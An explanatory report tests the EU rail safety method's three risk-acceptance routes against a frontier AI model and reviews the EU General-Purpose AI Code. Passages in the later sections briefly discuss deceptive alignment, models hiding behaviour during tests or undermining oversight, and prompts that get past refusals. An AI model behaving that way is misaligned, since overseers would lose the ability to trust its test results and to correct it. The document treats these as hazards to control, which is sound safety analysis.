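# Whether the European rail system's three ways of accepting risk can be used for a new frontier AI model

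## What is the European rail method for accepting risk?

The Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment (CSM-RA) is the procedure a company uses to show that a change it wants to make to the railway in the European Union is acceptably safe. The change may be technical, such as a new signalling system, or it may concern how a railway operates its trains or organises its staff. The procedure centres on three ways of accepting the risk of a hazard. The company can apply a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe in service, or estimate the risk explicitly and judge the result against a criterion. The legal name for each way is "risk acceptance principle", shortened here to "route".

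A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writers on AI safety who want developers to produce safety cases borrow the idea from older industries, including rail. *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (Jovicic, 2009), from the European Railway Agency (now the European Union Agency for Railways), describes the safety cases for the driverless Copenhagen Metro. There was one for the whole system and further ones for each technical sub-system, the civil works, the installation, the vehicles and the operator. Any safety case has to end in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the CSM-RA lists the grounds on which a company may reach that judgement.

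No published author seems to have tested a frontier model against the three routes. Any comparison between rail and AI without a named author is based only on the wording of the rail rules.

### Origins and legal status

Before 2009, EU Member States had no common way of deciding whether a part of the railway was safe enough. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009) lists this among the obstacles to opening the rail market. Each state would do its own assessment of a system, even one that had already been developed and proved safe in another state. According to *Managing Change* (Dacre and Lane, 2014), a paper from the British rail safety body RSSB, the common process aims to ensure that companies make changes safely and that nobody uses safety as a "virtuous barrier" to keep competitors out.

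The method had a commercial purpose from the start, alongside the aim of maintaining or improving safety. The commercial purpose explains some of its less obvious rules. Once a system has gone through the process, no other assessment body may question the resulting report, provided the new user shows that the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and that equivalent acceptance criteria apply. A national safety authority, the state's rail regulator, may not ask for extra checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The CSM-RA therefore restrains regulators as well as companies, which matters when it is proposed as a model for stricter oversight in other fields.

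The Agency recommended a first version of the method in December 2007, and the Commission adopted it as Regulation 352/2009 in April 2009. It took effect in stages because a formal risk-based approach was still fairly new in some Member States. It applied to significant technical changes to vehicles and to certain other major subsystems from July 2010, and to everything else from July 2012. By then the Commission had already asked the Agency for a revision, partly because the rules on the qualification of independent checkers were weak. A proposer could appoint another organisation or one of its own departments as the checker, and the Commission wanted a proper scheme of accreditation or recognition so that practice would not differ from state to state.

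The result was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which applied from 21 May 2015 and repealed the 2009 regulation on the same day. Two months later the Commission amended it through Regulation 2015/1136, mainly in the part on explicit risk estimation. The 2009 text had set one numerical criterion for technical systems, which was no more than one failure per billion operating hours where a failure could lead directly to catastrophe. The amendment replaced this with two design targets. The limit of one failure per billion hours now applies where the potential accident would typically affect many people and kill several. A less strict limit of one failure per ten million hours applies where it would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

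The consolidated text of 3 August 2015 lists Regulation 2015/1136 as the only amendment up to that date, but it does not cover later changes. Great Britain has since left the EU, and new EU amendments no longer apply there automatically, so the British and EU versions may now differ. Anyone who applies the method today has to check the current text in each jurisdiction.

### From the system definition to the declaration

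The work falls mainly to two parties, the proposer and the assessment body. The proposer is the organisation making the change, which may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager (the company in charge of track and signals), a firm responsible for maintaining vehicles, or a manufacturer or other applicant seeking approval. It is responsible for the whole risk assessment, including risks introduced by its suppliers and their subcontractors. The assessment body checks the proposer's work. It must be independent, competent, and accredited or recognised for the task, but it may be part of the proposer's organisation. The proposer appoints it unless other legislation already designates one.

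The full process applies when the proposer judges a change significant, based on criteria such as its novelty and the worst credible failure. The process starts with a document that sets out who will do what, followed by a system definition. The definition covers the system's purpose, functions, boundary, connections with other systems, operating environment and existing safety measures, as well as the assumptions that limit the assessment. Dacre and Lane treat the definition as a live document because the team updates it with details settled later in the risk assessment.

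Once the system is defined, a team with wide-ranging expertise looks for hazards. The European Commission defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". The proposer must find all reasonably foreseeable hazards, both in the system as a whole and at its interfaces. If a risk is so small that a further safety measure would be unreasonable, experts may class it as "broadly acceptable" and analyse it no further. They must still record the hazard and justify the classification. They must also ensure that all these small risks together stay below a defined share of the overall risk. Otherwise, a proposer could split one large risk into many negligible ones.

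For each remaining hazard, the proposer picks one or more of the three routes. Each route supplies grounds for calling the risk acceptable and indicates the safety measures that make it so. The measures the proposer selects become safety requirements, and each organisation responsible for a requirement must show that it is met before the proposer can accept the change. According to Dacre and Lane, organisations can do this by testing, inspection, analysis or a mixture. If a measure turns out to be inadequate, or the work uncovers a new hazard, the proposer assesses the risk again. The assessment ends only when the proposer has shown that the system meets all the requirements and no further reasonably foreseeable hazard remains to consider.

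The hazard record lists every hazard with its origin, the measures against it, the assumptions behind them, the route by which the proposer accepted the risk and the organisation in charge of control. Jovicic gives a sample record for a train's on-board control system. One entry covers a maximum speed set too high, either because maintenance staff configured the equipment wrongly or because the driver entered wrong data. The entry lists a hazard study as the origin, the train operator as the actor in charge and explicit risk estimation as the route. The measures are two procedures, one for approving configuration data and one for data entry by drivers. The hazard's status is "controlled", with a note that the manufacturer has transferred it to the operator. Under the regulation, a transferred hazard counts as controlled only when the receiving organisation has evaluated the risk itself and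 everyone concerned agrees on the solution. After the change goes into operation, the company that runs the system keeps the record up to date.

An independent assessment runs alongside these steps. The assessment body studies the change, examines how the proposer managed safety and quality during design and implementation, and judges both the process and its results. Its report must state the limits of its scope and any breach of the regulation that it found. The body cannot veto the change. The proposer decides whether and how to take the conclusions into account, and must justify and document any disagreement.

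The last step is a written declaration by the proposer that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level". This covers only the hazards the team found, so a proposer can make the declaration honestly and still be wrong about the system. The regulation guards against this with a broad team, an outside check and a duty to reopen the assessment, but none of these helps much with a hazard that no competent expert would have thought of.

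### Three routes within one change

The regulation defines a code of practice as a "written set of rules that ..." can control one or more specific hazards. A reference system is "a system proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", against which the proposer can compare a new system. Risk estimation produces a measure of risk through "estimation of frequency, consequence analysis and their integration".

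If a suitable code of practice controls a hazard, or a suitable reference system covers it, the regulation treats the risk as acceptable and the proposer need not quantify it. The people who wrote the code or approved the older system have already judged how much risk is tolerable. Explicit risk estimation does not rely on an earlier judgement of this kind, so the proposer must estimate the risk and compare it with a criterion derived from EU legislation or from national rules that the state has notified.

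Most real changes use more than one of the routes, and Jovicic gives an example from signalling. On the existing line, a loop sits beside the track before a signal. When the section beyond the signal becomes free, the loop and its encoder release the signal and extend the approaching train's "movement authority", its permission to proceed. The proposer wants to replace the loop with a radio link over GSM, the mobile telephone standard. It judges the change significant, mainly because it is complex and new, and a group of experts meets to look for hazards. The obvious hazard is that the new equipment lets a train proceed while the train ahead still occupies the section.

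The table shows how the hazards in Jovicic's account fall under the routes.

| Hazard | Route | Grounds for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A train receives permission to enter a section that another train still occupies | Reference system | The old loop had an acceptable level of safety, and the experts derive the requirements for the radio link from it |
| A hacker transmits unsafe information over the open radio link | Code of practice | The standard EN 50159-2, on safety-related communication over open networks, prescribes encryption and protection of data |
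| A message arrives late, or the link transmits a stored one | Code of practice | The same standard prescribes message sequencing and time stamps |
| The radio controller itself fails | Explicit risk estimation, with a code of practice for the software | The numerical criterion for technical systems applies, and the developers follow the software standard EN 50128 |

The comparison with the loop is valid only where the two systems are alike. The loop was not an open radio link, so its good record is no evidence that the radio system is safe from hackers. The team therefore used explicit risk estimation to examine the differences between loop and radio, and found the two communication hazards. It then addressed them by a different route, using measures from an existing standard.

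The example has limits as evidence. The assessment took place before the CSM-RA existed, and Jovicic mapped it onto the method afterwards to show how close established practice already was to it. His account contains no estimated rates, so it shows how the work was divided between the routes but not how demanding any of them was. He also warns that nobody may use the example as a reference system for another change, because each significant change needs its own assessment.

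### Who chooses the route

The proposer chooses which route to use. The European Commission stated this in the preamble to the 2013 regulation, and in the annex it instructed assessment bodies to "refrain from imposing" a route. The proposer must show that it has applied the chosen route adequately and used the routes consistently. The assessment body can object on either point, but it cannot demand a calculation where the proposer has relied on a code, or a code where the proposer has relied on a calculation.

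Point 2.5.1 of the annex, however, seems to imply a sequence. If neither a code of practice nor a reference system covers a hazard, the proposer must demonstrate acceptability by explicit risk estimation. Two other provisions strengthen this impression by requiring the proposer to analyse whether relevant codes cover the hazards and whether a similar system does. Explicit risk estimation then looks like the method a proposer uses after finding that neither alternative applies.

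Some guidance therefore sets out the routes in a fixed order. Jovicic tests whether the billion-hour criterion applies to the speed computation in the European Train Control System, whose on-board equipment computes the train's speed, informs the driver and applies the brakes if the train goes too fast. The first step is to check whether a code of practice or a reference system can control the hazard. Jovicic assumes that the design is new and innovative, so neither can. The next steps are to check whether the hazard could end in catastrophe, which it could through derailment, and whether the failure would lead there directly. It would, because the driver and the automatic brake rely on the same computed speed, and neither would detect that it was too low. Once these conditions are met, the numerical criterion applies, together with the strictest class of development process. This order closely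 follows the 2009 regulation, which reserved the criterion for technical failures that codes and reference systems did not cover.

The current text, though, does not impose a strict order. It requires explicit risk estimation for hazards that the other two methods leave uncovered, and does not forbid it for the rest. Under point 2.5.4, the proposer need not add an explicit estimate where a code of practice or a reference system already makes the risk acceptable. The text also does not rank codes of practice above reference systems. If one of them fails for a given hazard, the proposer may turn to the other or go straight to an estimate.

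Jovicic's own collection is evidence that the CSM-RA does not require a proposer to try codes of practice and reference systems before explicit risk estimation. It includes a Swedish guideline for railway tunnels that made no provision for either and called for a risk analysis in every case. The analyst added up the consequences of all accident types to get one figure for the tunnel and compared it with the safety of open track. Jovicic concluded that a proposer could use this guideline within the CSM-RA without difficulty, as a form of explicit risk estimation.

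In practice, companies tend to use explicit risk estimation only where codes and comparisons are impractical or insufficient. Dacre and Lane describe it as usually the slowest and most resource-intensive of the routes, because the analyst has to build something bespoke. The European Commission noted that proposers often use it for complex or innovative changes. The clearest example in Jovicic's collection is a German plan to run trains on conventional lines purely by radio control. The planners had no engineering rules to follow and no earlier system to compare it with, so they derived a tolerable level of passenger risk from accident statistics and set out to show that the new procedure stayed below it. The national safety authority followed and assessed the analysis, but Germany never introduced the system.

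Dacre and Lane also work through a case in which all three routes were candidates for a single hazard. A British infrastructure manager has to make a station accessible and decides to build a footbridge. The hazard is that a derailed train strikes one of the supports. The case combines and simplifies real decisions.

The Structural Eurocodes, the European design standards for structures, are a code of practice that covers this hazard. They prescribe how much impact a support must withstand if it stands within five metres of the centre line of the track. If a bridge met those values, the risk from this hazard would be accepted without further analysis. But such a bridge would be expensive, and the manager doubts that it makes sense at this station.

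The manager then considers the simpler bridges it has recently built elsewhere, none of which meets the Eurocode values. It concludes that none is similar enough, because trains pass this station faster and the track is curved, so a derailed train is more likely to reach a support. Dacre and Lane add that a clean service record would probably not have been enough. Footbridges fail so rarely that years without a collapse are weak evidence that a given design is sound, so the manager would also have needed evidence of the engineering behind the older bridges.

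The remaining method is explicit risk estimation. The manager takes a published model of trains hitting structures, adjusts it for the curve using expert judgement, and converts the risk into money using the official British value for preventing a fatality. Strengthening the supports to a level below the Eurocode forces would bring benefits worth half its cost. A compliant impact wall would bring benefits worth a tenth of its additional cost. British law obliges the manager to adopt a measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Given the uncertainty in the model, the manager decides that only the wall's cost is grossly disproportionate, so it strengthens the supports and leaves out the wall.

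The way of accepting risk therefore affected what the manager built. Under the code of practice, the station would have had a stronger and more expensive bridge, though both bridges count as acceptably safe. The case also shows how the proposer's freedom of choice fits with point 2.5.1. A code that covered the hazard was available, but the Eurocodes themselves allow a risk assessment in place of the prescribed forces, so the manager broke no rule by estimating the risk instead. The hazard was "not covered" only in the sense that the manager had chosen not to pay for a bridge designed to withstand those forces.

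## Can a frontier model be defined well enough to enter the process?

Before a proposer can choose a route for any hazard, it has to judge whether the change is significant, define the system and identify the hazards. The infrastructure manager that wanted a footbridge had little trouble with these steps, because it knew what the bridge was for, where it would stand and how the trains would pass it. A new frontier model would almost certainly count as a significant change. The first difficulty is defining the system, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with the model.

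### The six criteria

If a change affects safety at all, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. The European Commission lists six criteria for this in Article 4 but gives no scores or thresholds for them. If the proposer decides the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision.

If the developer of a model is the proposer and the model's release is the change, the answers depend on the form of release. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and people use it over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model privately, and nobody can recall those copies. The table applies the wording of the six criteria to both forms.

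| Criterion | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence: the credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | Depends on the use | Depends on the use, and whoever runs the model can leave out the developer's filters |
| Novelty, for the sector and for the organisation | High if the model can do what no earlier model could; also high for a hospital using its first model | The same |
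| Complexity | High | High |
| Inability to monitor the change and intervene | Low: the developer can log use and block accounts | High: the developer cannot see private use |
| Inability to return to the earlier system | Low: the developer can withdraw the model | High: the copies stay in circulation |
| Accumulated small changes | The developer makes them and can count them | Anyone can make them and nobody can count them |

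The first criterion needs the most judgement. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a danger threshold set by the AI company Google DeepMind for models that would significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. It notes that harm also requires a person with hostile intent and access to the necessary resources. In rail terms, legal controls on dangerous materials are a barrier outside the system. The developer may count them, but not the rarity of hostile users, because the regulation defines a barrier as a risk control measure. With a very large number of users, the developer has to treat the presence of one hostile user as credible.

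The last criterion suits AI well. A developer might give a hosted model a search tool in one month and permission to run code in the next, and judge each change minor. Article 4 requires the proposer to consider such changes together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. A model with new tools may therefore need a new assessment even if its weights are the same.

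Novelty and complexity alone would probably make either form of release significant, so the full process would apply to both. The difference between them matters more afterwards, because several duties assume that somebody operates the system and can change it. A hosted model is also less reversible than it appears in the table. Withdrawing it does not undo what users have already learned from it, and if someone steals the weights, the developer is in the same position as one that published them.

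### Filling in the definition

Point 2.1.2 of the regulation's annex lists seven items that a system definition must address, beginning with the system's "intended purpose". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts a definition that also includes tasks the system was not specifically trained to do. A developer could truthfully write that its model is meant to help users with whatever they ask, but this would not rule out any use. Habli and colleagues find that developers rarely specify the context in which they intend a general-purpose model to work, which conflicts with the long-established principle that safety depends on context.

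The second item, functions, has the same problem. The train-control computer described earlier has a short list of functions, and engineers can say how each might fail. A language model has either one function, turning an input into an output, or as many functions as its users discover. The single function is too abstract to derive a particular hazard from, and the list of uses is never complete.

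A frontier model's boundaries and interfaces are hard to define because many firms handle the same model. Ziosi and colleagues describe how firms adapt a model and reuse it across sectors, which makes users harder to distinguish from producers. There is no standard method for listing the dependencies between these firms or for stating who is responsible for each interface.

The rail rules are written as if the parties at an interface know one another. Anyone who finds a safety measure inadequate must tell the proposer, who informs the organisation that implements the measure. That organisation must then warn everyone affected, including, as far as it knows them, the users of other systems that rely on the same measure. A hosted model could have a similar chain of warnings. A customer that found a way round the model's refusals would tell the developer, and the developer would alert its other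 customers, but a developer that publishes weights does not know whom to alert.

The regulation's examples of the system's environment are heat, shocks, vibration, electromagnetic interference and operational use. Engineers of narrow AI systems have an equivalent, the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as the conditions under which a system is meant to function safely, which experts traditionally write down early in development. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining such conditions for more general AI too. It notes that most algorithm audits examine general properties and ignore the conditions of use, whereas no standard method exists for assessing a "generic" vehicle across every domain.

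The remaining items are the existing safety measures and the assumptions that limit the assessment. A developer can list its safety measures, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that many controls for frontier AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. The developer can use the assumptions to disclose what testing did not cover. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. The developer would have to record the assumption that users can get no more out of the model than its testers did, which could fail as soon as somebody built a better tool around the model.

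### Model, product or deployment

A developer could make the definition easier by limiting it to something smaller than "the model and all its uses". The main options are the model itself, a product built on it, or one deployment of that product.

A definition of the model alone leaves out most of what a hazard analysis needs. Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, because harm needs a wider system and a social setting. It still makes sense to examine the model by itself, because the developer knows more than any customer about how it was trained, and a dangerous capability in the model could reappear in every product built on it. Habli and colleagues compare such capabilities to a common cause failure, the engineering term for one fault that disables several parts of a system at once.

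A product built on a model is easier to define than the model itself. A chatbot's developer knows its interface, filters and terms of use, although its purpose remains almost as open as the model's.

A team can fill in all seven items for a single deployment. For example, a hospital might use a model to draft discharge letters. The purpose is clear, the boundary includes the patient records and the doctor who signs, and the main safety measure is the doctor's review. The team has to assume that the doctor actually reads the letter. It can then name hazards, such as a letter that omits an allergy. However, each deployment needs a separate assessment, since the rail rules let an assessment carry over only where the conditions of use are the same. A hospital also has few ways to check how the developer trained the model.

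The CSM-RA already has a way of connecting these levels. When a proposer uses the design targets for a technical system, it must identify the conditions for integrating that system safely and transfer them to whoever is responsible for the integration. An AI developer could likewise require that a person check every letter. But a transfer needs the recipient's agreement. A hospital can agree to such terms in a contract, but someone who downloads the weights anonymously has not agreed to them. Defining the system narrowly would not limit the developer's duty either, because under point 1.2.7 the proposer must ensure that risk management covers the system's integration into the railway as a whole, however it defines the system. For a general-purpose model, the counterpart of "the railway as a whole" would be a large part of society.

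Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a safety case with several levels, called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. The top level concerns ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it, an argument about the whole system covers the hazards in its actual setting, inside and outside the conditions its designers planned for. Further arguments cover the AI models within the system, with separate templates for specialised and general-purpose models.

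Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They want developers to ensure with high confidence that a model does not behave this way, without declaring the model safe or unsafe. The safety risk assessment follows once the deployment is settled.

Their examples show how much a definition helps. For a satellite system that detects wildfires, they list two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, and set requirements such as identifying 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. For general-purpose models, they offer an argument template and published test results, but no comparable requirements. Waiting until the deployment is known to assess risk also suits hosted models better than published weights. Publishing weights is irreversible, and the developer decides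 to do it before anyone knows what the deployments will be, so the assessment comes too late to inform that decision.

### Hazards that nobody has found yet

The proposer must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, but the regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why the hazards of frontier AI are hard to foresee. There is little historical experience, and incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which may favour publicised events over likely or severe ones. Small differences in prompting can change test results considerably. Many serious harms appear only after companies have built a model into applications and deployed them widely. A diligent team can therefore miss a capability that users discover a month after release.

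Whether the developer has then failed in its duty depends on how specific a hazard has to be. If the duty covers only particular hazards that a competent team could have named, the developer has done nothing wrong and can sign the declaration truthfully. But developers know that their tests are incomplete, so the discovery of a new capability after release is foreseeable. If the duty covers hazards this general, the developer would have to enter "undiscovered capabilities" in the hazard record and find measures against them.

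The broader reading has some support in the text. Point 2.2.5 requires only enough detail to identify where safety measures are expected to control the risks, and even a vague hazard of this kind is enough to identify gradual release, monitoring and the power to withdraw the model as measures. A developer can apply all three to a hosted model, but once it has published the weights, it can neither monitor private use nor withdraw the copies, so the hazard would stay open in the record.

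The regulation also relies on the company running the system to keep the hazard record up to date after acceptance. If a model's weights are published, thousands of operators may run it, and none of them has to keep a record.

Better methods of identifying hazards could reduce the number of surprises. Companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds no description of a systematic method. Mylius proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation and rail. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then maps who or what controls each process in the system. Next, the analyst checks whether each control action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or lasts the wrong length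 of time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

Mylius applied the method to a published scenario in which an AI company's staff use a model of unknown trustworthiness for internal research. Mylius defined the system as the whole company, including its staff and monitoring software but not the internet. In one of the resulting scenarios, staff delay shutting the model down because of commercial pressure to finish the work. This delay has nothing to do with the model's abilities, so tests of the model alone would not reveal it.

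Mylius demonstrated STPA on only one of 18 hazards and did not study a real company. More importantly, the analysis started from a list of hazards that Mylius assumed an earlier exercise had produced. Mylius used STPA to find new causes of a known hazard, which is useful, but this is not evidence that the method would reveal an unknown capability.

A more recent application suggests that STPA works best on a bounded use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a class of tools in which a language model helps engineers analyse safety. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed while validation errors remain, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. Each hazard leads to a specific safety constraint. The CSM-RA prescribes no technique for identifying hazards, so a proposer could use STPA.

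### Misuse and models that pursue goals

Rail law defines risk as the frequency of accidents and incidents that result in harm, and the severity of that harm. Frequency is a sensible measure for a component that wears out, because its failure rate does not depend on anyone's intentions. A person who wants to misuse a model searches for an input that works, repeats it and may share it with others. The failure rate before that discovery is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards, and each new safeguard changes what attackers try.

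The model's own goal-directed behaviour causes a different problem. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. If such a model behaved well only when it detected a test, the developer would measure a low failure rate that did not predict its behaviour in use.

The word "accident" fits both cases badly. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety work has historically focused on accidental harm, and Mylius avoids the word so that the analysis can cover deliberate misuse.

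Even so, the CSM-RA can handle hostile acts better than its definition of risk suggests. Jovicic treats the hacker in his signalling example as a hazard without estimating how often anyone would try. A weakness that an attacker could exploit fits the rail definition of a hazard. Estimating frequency becomes a serious obstacle when the proposer has to rank hazards by risk or estimate a risk explicitly. Even then, the estimate may be qualitative.

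The regulation also helpfully defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, which fits a model whose refusals a particular prompt reliably gets past. A related term, systematic fault, covers inherent faults in a system's specification. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification, where the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted.

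The comparison breaks down when a model does what a malicious user asks. The same report defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. In misuse, the model does what the user intended but not what the developer intended, so whether anything has failed depends on whose intention counts. The hazard is the model's competence, which a method designed to find failures may overlook.

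### Taking hazards one at a time

A developer could reply that it can start without a complete definition of the model. The CSM-RA lets a route cover one, several or all hazards, and each hazard may be judged individually in an explicit estimate. To deal with the risk that a model helps someone to make a biological weapon, the developer can concentrate on who might try, what help they would need and which barriers stand in their way, and ignore the model's use in writing discharge letters. Mylius similarly argues that if threat modelling has singled out particular hazards, for example because of their potential impact, safety work should focus on preventing them instead of aiming for full coverage.

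Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, build an example along these lines. Their safety case has to show that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its two "hazardous events" are deceptive alignment and the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence from existing research. They criticise earlier safety cases for frontier AI because these mostly justify a finished model at the moment of release. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps in the argument.

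Feakins and colleagues' example is an illustration and does not assess a real model. It also shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but a capability is a condition that may exist for years without any event. Under the rail definition, the capability would be the hazard and an attack that relied on it would be the accident.

They also ask when a misspecified goal becomes a hazard. Some researchers count only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, and it is unclear who should set such limits. The CSM-RA partly answers the question because its definition of a hazard does not include severity. The proposer records the condition first and then considers how serious the risk is.

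Assessing individual hazards does not complete the process, though, because the duty covers every reasonably foreseeable hazard. A developer could try to set the others aside as broadly acceptable, but their combined share of the overall risk is limited. Applying that limit requires some idea of the overall risk, and therefore a view of the uses the developer had hoped to leave out.

Measures against one hazard can also create another. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback to reduce harmful answers, which can make it more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The developer would have to add that effect to the hazard record and assess it. The developer could get as far as choosing a route for the weapons hazard, but could not yet sign the declaration for the model.

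## Is there a code of practice that settles the risks of a frontier model?

Once the developer has recorded the weapons hazard, it has to choose one of the three ways of accepting the risk. A code of practice would take the least work, because the rail rules let the proposer stop analysing a hazard once a suitable code controls it. No AI document now in force is such a code for a frontier model's most serious hazards. Existing rules come much closer for a few narrow hazards, above all theft of the model's weights.

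### What a code has to do

The European Commission set three conditions for a code of practice (point 2.3.2 of the regulation's annex). It must be widely recognised in the railway industry, be relevant to controlling the hazard in the system under assessment, and be available to assessment bodies on request so that they can check the proposer's work.

These conditions are somewhat flexible. A proposer may use a little-known code if it justifies the choice and the assessment body accepts it. A record of companies successfully applying a code in similar cases is enough to show that it is relevant, but a proposer may show this in another way. The EU's technical specifications for railway subsystems and safety rules that a state has notified can also serve as codes, as long as they are relevant to the hazard.

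Under point 2.3.5, the risk of a hazard that such a code controls "shall be considered acceptable". The proposer need not analyse the risk further and enters the code in the hazard record as a safety requirement. Hazard identification can also be limited to checking that the code is relevant and listing where the design departs from it. If codes control every hazard, the process consists of little more than that check, the documentation and the independent assessment.

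A proposer that departs from a code must demonstrate at least the same level of safety.

### How railways have used the route

The regulation required the rail agency to study how proposers use the method, including cases where codes cover every hazard. *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018) gives the results. The agency sent a questionnaire to 115 organisations: 28 national safety authorities, 22 other bodies that certify maintenance companies, and 65 assessment bodies. Only 38 replied, about a third, although the law required the authorities and the certifiers to help.

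The replies confirmed that companies rarely estimated risk explicitly, except for signalling and innovative technical solutions. The companies preferred codes of practice and, to some extent, reference systems.

Jovicic, however, called the experience with these two routes "very poor and unsatisfactory" when measured against the regulation's requirements. Where a well-known standard existed, companies applied it without further thought and often forgot to check that it was relevant to the hazard. They also often failed to note in the hazard record which code controlled which hazard. As a result, a company might impose a restrictive operating rule when a better design would have prevented the problem.

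Companies also used codes of practice to argue that a change was not significant. Proposers judged only 2 to 5% of changes to be significant, largely, according to Jovicic, because they wanted to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessment body. He estimated that no more than 10 to 15% of train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies understood the method and applied it correctly.

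Regulators, certifiers and assessors gave these answers, not the companies themselves, and assessors earn more when companies call more changes significant. On the other hand, some authorities and assessors who saw the draft thought it made the big companies look better than they were. The agency attributed the trouble to inexperience and recommended training instead of a revision. But an easy route may also attract people who have not met its conditions, and training would then only partly solve the problem.

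A rail company that skips the relevance check is probably still using a standard written for a physical hazard, but an AI developer that skips it could be relying on a document that controls no particular hazard.

### The GPAI Code

The obvious candidate is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of that chapter.

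A company that signs this chapter makes ten commitments. It writes a framework for managing severe risks, identifies and analyses the risks of each model, and goes ahead only if it finds them acceptable. It takes safety and security measures and reports on them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these rules. It also assigns responsibility for the risks within the company, reports serious incidents and keeps records.

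The GPAI Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The Code names the weapons hazard but is vague about how to control it. Signatories must take "appropriate" safety measures that hold up well enough against people trying to defeat them. The Code lists eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. It does not say which of these a given model needs or how well any of them has to work. It acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

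The GPAI Code is closer to a set of instructions for explicit risk estimation than to a code of practice in the rail sense. A rail code allows the proposer to stop analysing a hazard, but the GPAI Code requires the signatory to model how each risk could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity, and compare the result with tiers that the signatory has defined itself. The signatory must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A lighter procedure exists for models no more capable than one the signatory has already assessed.

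The code does better on recognition. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole document, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. A proposer could still fairly claim that much of the industry recognises the code.

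An assessor can read the GPAI Code freely, but it is harder to find out what each signatory does under it. The AI Office receives each company's unredacted framework, while the public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticises this restriction because it limits outside scrutiny.

The GPAI Code is too new to have a record of success. Nobody has yet shown that it has reduced the harm caused by signatories' models.

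### Legal force of codes and standards

The AI Act treats a code differently from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. For AI, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

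The GPAI Code does not have this effect. Its drafters stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, call it an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Article 55 of the Act lets developers of the most advanced models rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. Commentators sometimes miss this distinction. CSET, for example, says the GPAI Code gives a presumption of conformity.

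Even a presumption of conformity does less than a rail code. It concerns the company's legal duties, whereas point 2.3.5 of the rail rules applies directly to the risk of a named hazard. An authority that presumes a quality management system to be lawful has not judged whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

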